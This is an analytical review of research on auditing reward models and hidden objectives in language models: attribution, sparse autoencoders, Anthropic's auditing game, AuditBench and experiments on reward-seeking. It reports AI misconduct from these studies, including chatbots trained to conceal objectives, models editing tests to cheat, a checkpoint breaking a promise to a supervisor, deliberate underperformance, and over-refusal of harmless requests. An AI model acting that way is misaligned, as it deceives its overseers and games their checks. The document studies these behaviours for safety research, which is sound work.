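Nadaf applied both methods to ArmoRM and the Llama-based Skywork v0.2. Attribution, run on 200 pairs of answers for each of three qualities, almost always placed the last MLP among the ten largest contributors. Patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution, and Nadaf patched only one pair for each quality. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of each block's contribution and the size of its effect.

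| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These figures would be close to 1 if attribution predicted the effect of swapping a block's output. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, the most of any block, but swapping its output barely changed the score. Swapping the first MLP's output changed the score by 30.31 points.

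Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that other paths through the network can compensate for a late block but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early one. This may be true of most blocks, but it can't explain the last MLP, because only the final rescaling comes after it. Swapping that MLP's output should, by the formula, change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. Perhaps it contributes about the same to both, in which case the 5.60 doesn't help explain why one answer beat the other. Otherwise the patching may be at fault, for instance in how it aligns answers of different lengths.

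The 30.31 figure is also suspicious because good and bad answers differed by only 6.4 points on average. The swap probably put the network into a state that no real text would produce. With three pairs per model, the experiment is a useful warning against treating contributions as causes, but it provides little evidence about where these models form their preferences.

A real effect can be attributed to the wrong concept. Nadaf also built a direction in activation space for each of several concepts and added it to the activations. In the Skywork model, adding one unit of the "confidence" direction raised the reward by 0.77, and adding one unit of its opposite, "hedging", raised it by 0.71. The two directions probably share a component unrelated to certainty. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the same preference with a fixed hedging phrase added to the answer.

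### Sparse autoencoders

Layers and individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for any one text. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active with strength $f_i$, then at the last layer

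$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

The number $w \cdot d_i$ shows whether the feature raises the reward model's score, and an auditor can compute it without scoring any text. The auditor names the feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Nadaf proposed this decomposition but did not run it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists features of this kind, such as one for offering guidance and support, which has a small positive weight. *SAFER* (2025) ranks a reward model's features by how much more active they are on preferred than on rejected answers in safety data. That ranking finds features that correlate with preference but, like attribution, doesn't show that those features cause the preference.

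*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post from 2024, also checked its features by editing answers. It studied a reward model with 7 billion parameters and 32,000 features in each of six layers. It used a quick approximation to pick the 300 features likely to matter most, then deleted them one at a time. Deleting a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses or raised it for polite exchanges. As expected, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

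Deleting the features usually removed only part of the difference, so they didn't fully explain the preferences. Edits suggested by features for film titles and famous names didn't work at all. A reader asked whether the common practice of looking at high-scoring answers and editing them could have found the same quirks. The author replied that features also show what else an edit changed, such as a full stop lost in shortening an answer, but had not compared the two approaches.

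Another reader counted strings in the preference data. A web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199, which probably explains the penalty. Counting strings takes almost no effort and, for this fault, would have raised the same suspicion as training an SAE.

### Editing the neurons behind a bias

Internal access also makes it possible to repair a reward model without retraining it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) chose five biases in advance: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples, they measured how each neuron's activation rose or fell with each attribute. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so that their activations no longer varied with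 attributes such as length or bold text.

In one example, a false answer about an "autumn hormone" in leaves, which was full of bold text, narrowly outscored a short correct one. After the intervention, the correct answer scored higher. The overall results are much less striking. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the Gemma-based GRM and the larger FsfairX. It also includes a simple length penalty that subtracts 0.001 points per character.

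| Reward model | Method | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.94% | 89.34% |
| GRM | Fixing neurons | 90.17% | 89.42% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.14% | 90.99% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| FsfairX | Fixing neurons | 95.25% | 78.02% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% |

If a reward model favours length, a correction should raise accuracy in the last column. Fixing neurons raised it by less than 0.1 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,210 pairs, in which case each model got just one more pair right. The length penalty, which needs no access to the network, gained 7 points on FsfairX but lost nearly 2 where the better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids this trade-off, but it also had very little effect. When applied to paragraphs,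 it made both models less accurate on the pairs it was meant to help with.

The researchers also used the reward models to label preference data for training two chatbots. With GRM's labels, fixing neurons raised the Llama chatbot's win rate in a public test from 47.47% to 50.13%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.18%. FsfairX's labels also produced better win rates after its neurons were fixed, but the answers it preferred had slightly more of four of the five attributes than before. A weaker preference for length or bold text therefore doesn't explain those gains, which may have come from chance or from a preference of the language model that judged the test.

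Most of the correlated neurons were in early layers, which suggests that the models pick up these attributes before processing much of the meaning. The intervention edited fewer than 2% of neurons, so a developer could apply it with little effort. But someone has to name a bias before the method can look for the neurons, so here access to the internals helped repair a known bias rather than discover a new one.

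### A blind auditing game

The closest thing to a direct comparison of methods comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a chatbot to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The chatbot was a language model rather than a reward model, but its hidden objective concerned reward models.

Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a chatbot on invented articles and papers that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The chatbot also began to exploit the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so, and it exploited new errors that it read about in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever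 it believed reward models favour. Further training taught it not to admit to this objective.

One of the chatbot's odd habits was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. Each team had to explain this habit and list related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of them. The hours below are the time a team took to discover that the chatbot had learned about these errors.

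| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, SAEs and training data | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, SAEs and training data | Odd answers, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Odd answers, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Never found it | More than 70 |

Team 1's solution came from a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features it activated. One was a feature for reward-model errors, and the training texts that activated it most included the invented articles. Team 3 forced the chatbot to begin its answers as if it were writing private notes about what not to mention. Some of the answers referred to reward models and an Oxford study. Searching the data for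 those words finds the articles, though the team had found them slightly earlier through a fictional name that the articles reused.

Team 1's time is not a fair sample, so the table does not establish a win for SAEs. The organisers had planned one team with SAEs and split it in two because this researcher found the answer in 90 minutes.

Marks and colleagues later ran the same sentence through an ordinary search tool that matches texts by meaning and does not use the chatbot. The 20th closest match was one of the invented articles, though only one text in 10,000 in the collection was invented. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a convenient way to search the training data.

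They then tested eight techniques, this time knowing the answer:

| Technique | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Data | Worked for some terms, if one knew what to look for |
| Search by meaning | Data | Often worked for descriptions of the errors, usually failed for examples of them |
| Forcing the first words of an answer | Control of the answer's opening | With one opening, 16% of answers described specific trained habits |
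| Having the model write as another persona | Control of the text format | Writing the user's messages exposed the secret in 1.2% of samples, narrating the assistant in 11.4% |
| Features active on a chosen text | Weights and data | Worked, including on examples where search by meaning failed |
| Features that change a behaviour when altered | Weights and data | Worked, but only with settings that an auditor might not have picked |
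| Features active where the assistant's turn begins | Weights and data | 2 of the 83 most persistent features concerned reward-model errors |
| Adding random noise to activations | Weights | Exposed the secret less than 1% of the time |

The best evidence that examining internals helps comes from the features active where the assistant's turn begins. That part of the text doesn't mention reward models, so a search by meaning has nothing to match. Marks and colleagues conclude that SAEs can uncover information that a model has but doesn't reveal in its outputs. However, they thought to look there only after noticing a feature that was active there, and the model had been trained on explicit descriptions of its own objective, which may have made the feature unusually clear.

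The game compares access to data better than it compares methods. All three teams with the training data succeeded, including the one that used only the chatbot's outputs, and the team without data failed. No team had the weights but not the data, so the game didn't test whether internals could have replaced the data. Even the SAEs depended on the data, since the teams learned what a feature meant by reading the training texts that activated it.

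### When the secret is harder to extract

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This model's objective was harder to uncover than the original's. After they trained the model to conceal it, forcing the first words of answers and sampling other personas revealed almost nothing.

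An SAE trained without the invented articles still contained a promising feature. It was active on the articles themselves and across habits that look unrelated, where the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or wrote unnecessary decimals. But in the original Llama model the feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might well have dismissed it. The researchers ran no auditing game, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

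Games with people are slow, and each person can play only once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the teams with AI agents and used the original game as one of its tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

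| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, one prompt at a time | About 35% |
| Completing plain text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's outputs, and most of their advantage came from trying many varied prompts. The five tools that examined the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its hidden behaviour from documents about it and had been only mildly trained to conceal it. They made no real difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and made results slightly worse when the training in concealment was stricter.

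In one case, SAE features seem to have prompted a question that nobody had asked. Ordinary investigations of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation found this trait in only 1 of 16 attempts. Features about governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the tools that used only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16. In other cases the agent had the right evidence and didn't use it. In one, features about the input and output formats of programming contests were evidence that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

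*Pando* (2026) explains how such comparisons can overstate the value of internal tools. If an agent with an SAE also asks better questions, the improvement may come from the questions, so each method should get the same record of prompts and answers. With the same record, internal methods never beat plain prompting when the model explained its behaviour truthfully. For cases where the model gave no explanation or a false one, the paper singles out gradient-based attribution, which is related to the saliency maps used on game rewards.

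How much internal tools help also depends on the hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in 163 models for medical settings. All three internal tools helped uncover biases about race, but one of them, activation steering, made biases about age harder to find. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports no clear gains for auditing agents from activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

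All these benchmarks plant a behaviour with narrow extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how researchers do this training and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### What carries over to reward models?

The argument for examining a network's internals is that a query tests only the input someone thought to try. No sample of ordinary answers would have hinted that Zhang and colleagues' gibberish would score highly. Inspecting a feature or a group of neurons might reveal such a weakness before anyone found the text that triggers it.

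There is still little evidence that opening the network helps with rare triggers. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) argues that reward models have special circuits for unusual inputs, that these circuits get too little training, and that language models learn to exploit them. The paper gives a detailed method for finding and repairing the circuits but reports no experiments. In the nearest test, from *AuditBench*, none of the internal tools helped detect a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Having the model write users' messages, with a helper, exposed this behavior in 29 of 32 investigations.

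The auditing game and the case of AI regulation provide better evidence that a network's internals can suggest hypotheses. The evidence that internals suggest hypotheses no other method would reach is much weaker, because searching the data or trying a wider range of prompts usually led to the same hypotheses. The main exception is the features active at the start of the assistant's turn.

Queries directly measure what the reward model rewards. If adding an invented quotation to an answer raises its score, the model favours the quotation in that answer, whatever its neurons are doing. The failed edits for film titles show that internal findings should also be tested with queries before anyone acts on them.

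Results on chatbots are also an uncertain guide here because a chatbot can conceal its objective, which is much of the reason to look inside it. A reward model outputs only a score, so it can't misreport its objective, and its score on a given answer is exactly what training will use. But this also rules out many of the methods that did best in these contests, because they worked by getting the chatbot to talk.

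In a fair test, researchers would plant a fault in a reward model, as Hahm and colleagues did with the word "AI", then give one team only the scores, a second the scores and the preference data, a third the scores and the weights, and a fourth all three. Anthropic's game had no team with the weights but not the data.

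## Does the reward's optimum tell us what the trained agent wants?

Users interact with the trained agent, not its reward function, so an auditor who has computed the reward's optimum still needs a reason to think that the agent resembles it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that there is usually no such reason.

### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Many people expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents once it becomes powerful enough.

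The argument against inferring a trained agent's goals from the reward's optimum starts from what reward does during training. In policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, the reward is a number in the formula that updates the network's weights. A high reward makes the preceding actions more likely in similar situations. The update works even if nothing in the network represents the reward.

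Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button produces reward. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of reward. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

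Training selects agents for getting reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people's goals are not about their genes.

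Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, because the trained agent probably won't maximise it. They should instead treat reward as a tool for building good habits. If this is right, a reward function with a terrible optimum could still train a harmless agent, or the reverse.

### When does training reach the optimum?

Turner accepts the proofs that some algorithms find the optimal policy. One of these is value iteration, which solved the corridor. If a hugely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration would eventually produce a policy of travelling there and taking it. But the proofs assume that the algorithm considers every action in every state. An agent that learns by experience would have to try them all, and Turner points out that a real agent would soon kill itself that way.

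Turner grants other exceptions in the essay. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by calculating future reward, maximises reward by definition. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training will also strengthen those thoughts whenever they lead to reward. Turner later limited the argument to policy gradient methods, and the essay leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large gap today, because such a model has been trained on text about graders and reward models before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025, Turner conceded that pretraining can supply thoughts about reward early on, and that RLHF may well reinforce them.

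Best-of-$n$ sampling is a practical counterpart to the exception for explicit maximisers. If a developer uses it for each user's request, the reward model's ranking directly determines which answer the user sees, whatever habits the language model has.

### Would a capable agent learn to seek reward anyway?

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training, over time, to favour reward-seeking. Jacob Cannell added that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would presumably pursue that reward.

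Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's view. If reward and task completion coincide early in training, the agent may come to want to complete the task. By the time it is clever enough to notice a difference between reward and task completion, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals. Christiano objected that this requires the reward to match the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

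Lukas Finnveden suggested when each side would be right. If the reward and the task diverge only when the agent seizes control of the reward, the agent could plausibly keep wanting to do the task. If they differ slightly everywhere, as they may with human feedback, the agent can almost always gain a little reward by working out what the rater will score highest.

Neither side offered an experiment, but Finnveden's suggestion matters for audits. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 is a large fault in the reward, but ordinary training would probably never reach it. A small bonus for confident wording applies to thousands of ordinary answers, so it repeatedly trains a language model to please its grader. If Finnveden is right, the small bonus is more likely than the much larger fault to produce an agent that seeks reward.

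### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a faultless reward, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

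In those levels, going to the coin and running right both collect it, so the reward did not favor either habit during training. If someone moves the coin, an agent that only runs right will miss it. An audit of the reward would reveal no problem, because the reward's optimum is to collect the coin wherever it is.

The corridor robot could fail in the same way. Trained on the correct reward, it might learn simply to go right. If someone then swaps the exits, so that cell 1 is worth 3 points and cell 4 is worth 1, going left from cell 2 returns 3 and going right returns 0.9. A robot that still goes right earns 2.1 less than it could, even though the reward function is correct in both corridors.

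In the brake-light example, by contrast, the learned reward was wrong, and an auditor could discover this by querying it. Someone has to test an agent with the coin in a new place to discover that it ignores the coin. Training a new agent on the same reward wouldn't help unless the tester also moved the coin, since the new agent could pick up the same habit.

More capable agents could have many other goals that fit their training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) discuss three proposals: that powerful AIs will pursue reward itself, that they will follow a mixture of habits suited to different contexts, or that they will have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three kinds of AI can behave in ways that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an AI might want to be deployed, regardless of reward. According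 to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, AIs that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment if their motives differ.

### Reconstructing a reward from a model's answers

If an agent's goal can differ from its reward, an auditor could try to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, using only answers sampled before and after RLHF.

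Like Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma with Llama, the method infers an answer's reward from how much more likely one model is to give it than the other. To avoid calculating these probabilities, Beigi and colleagues mix one answer from the trained model with four from the starting model. They then train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that it picks answer $i$ is

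$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

where $R$ is the network's score. If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network picks the right one with probability $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or about 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. To do well, it has to give high scores to whatever training made more common.

This recovers the reward only up to scale. In the earlier example, where the penalty strength was 0.25, training raised the gushing answer's share from 10% to 86% and lowered the plain answer's from 90% to 14%. The reconstructed scores would differ by log(0.86/0.10) − log(0.14/0.90), or about 4 points, although the reward model's scores differed by only 1. An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell a small reward under a weak penalty from a large reward under a strong one.

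To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained a Llama model on each of five known reward models and compared each reconstruction with the original. They also trained new language models on the reconstructions and had GPT-4 compare the new models' answers with those of the models trained on the original rewards.

| Measure | Results for the five reward models | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two rewards | 0.81 to 0.89 | 1 |
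| Pairs of answers on which they agree | 83.8% to 87.8% | 100% |
| Overlap between their top-scoring tenths | 88.9% to 93.2% | 100% |
| Win rate of the newly trained language model | 45.8% to 49.2% | 50% |

The match is looser when measured by KL divergence. In a comparison of several methods, the starting model had a divergence of 0.046 from the trained one, and the model trained on the reconstruction still had a divergence of 0.024. About half of the divergence remained, even though GPT-4 showed almost no preference between the answers.

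A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features. Given about 100 to 500 answers that exploit the original reward, the program flags features that contribute unusually heavily to those answers' scores. When an exploitative answer was paired with an ordinary one, the flagged features identified the exploitative one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward's score. In one test, retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. However, Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone must already know what exploitation looks like to supply the examples.

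They also acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and they ask only that theirs explain the change in behaviour. This may be enough to repair a known fault, but not to predict behaviour in new situations. On the coin agent's training levels, for example, a reward for collecting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would explain the agent's behaviour equally well. None of the measures in the table would show which was right, because none involves a situation where the two rewards predict different behaviour.

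An auditor who already has the reward model would care most about where the reconstruction disagrees with it. A disagreement could mean that the agent learned something its reward didn't favour. But the two rewards disagreed on more than 12% of pairs even in these controlled tests, so a disagreement could also be an error in the reconstruction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

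A tester can tell rival goals apart only in a situation where they lead to different behaviour. Creating one is easy when it only takes moving a coin. It is harder to distinguish a model that wants to please its user from one that wants a high score from its automated grader, because both goals usually lead to the same answer.

The full paper by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), sets the two against each other by changing the model's beliefs about what each prefers. A capable model could disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt, or recognise a test, so the researchers instead train the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present the preferences as facts. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

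Changing one belief would not be enough. Suppose a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and begins to write them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. The first learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the second learns the reverse. The measure is

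$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{1}(\text{comprehensions}) - \text{rate}_{2}(\text{comprehensions})$$

where the subscripts stand for the two copies. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users. This is a "what if" question put to the agent instead of the reward function.

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Besides the grader and users, the documents described the preferences of OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The choices were about three matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was compared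 with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any party in the documents. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tests.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is more worrying than the results on style, because the model breaks an explicit promise against what it has learned its developer wants, rather than making a harmless choice about quotation marks.

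The researchers also tested two open models that an outside group had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The table gives the grader gaps in percentage points. The gaps for the open models are averages over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Choice | Gap before further training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Comprehensions or loops | 33 | 86 |
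| Kimi K2.5 | Comprehensions or loops | 2 | 15 |

To test the method on models with known goals, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means a model's result can reflect its original leanings as well as its trained goal.

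### What could be wrong with the measurement?

In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team list several weaknesses of the work. The most serious is that the results don't show why a model sides with its grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, which would be far more dangerous. They suggest changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals, and seeing whether it still tries to please them.

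Another problem is that the conclusions are about the original model, but the measurements come from copies with extra training, and the two were not broadly compared on unrelated prompts. The extra training can also teach something unintended. When the researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a test, it sometimes concluded that it had already lost them and underperformed on purpose.

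Models also often failed to recall what the grader favored while working on harder tasks, even though they could answer direct questions about it. A small gap may therefore mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or only that it didn't recall the documents. Failed recall is a less likely explanation for a large gap, so the method is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and safety training might have changed the result. At least for language models after heavy reinforcement learning, the evidence still counts against Turner's 2022 expectation that reward would not be a primary motive.

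But a model that seeks reward may still not reach the reward's optimum, because it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The experiment depends on this, since it gives the model false beliefs. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly recognises that it is being tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the grader rewards following them. The chatbot in Anthropic's auditing game likewise exploited supposed reward-model errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. An auditor who examined only the actual reward function would predict neither behaviour.

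### Which faults will training reinforce?

On Turner's argument, the reward function still has a large influence on the agent, because it determines which of the agent's actions become more frequent. If the agent shows behaviour that a faulty reward favours during training, it will tend to show that behaviour more often afterwards, whatever it wants. Suppose a language model gives a gushing answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores a gushing answer 1 and a plain answer 0. The average score is 0.1, so each gushing answer scores 0.9 above average, and a policy gradient update makes such answers more likely. The fault has no effect if the model never gives a gushing answer during training.

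A reward's optimum doesn't reliably show what the trained agent wants. An agent trained on a faulty reward may never have found the behaviour the reward favours, like the corridor robot that never discovers parking, and one trained on a correct reward may still run past the coin. Finding out which faults an agent has requires testing the agent, though an audit of the reward can suggest what to test for. For example, if a reward model gives extra points for invented quotations, a tester can ask the trained model about made-up events and count the quotations it invents.
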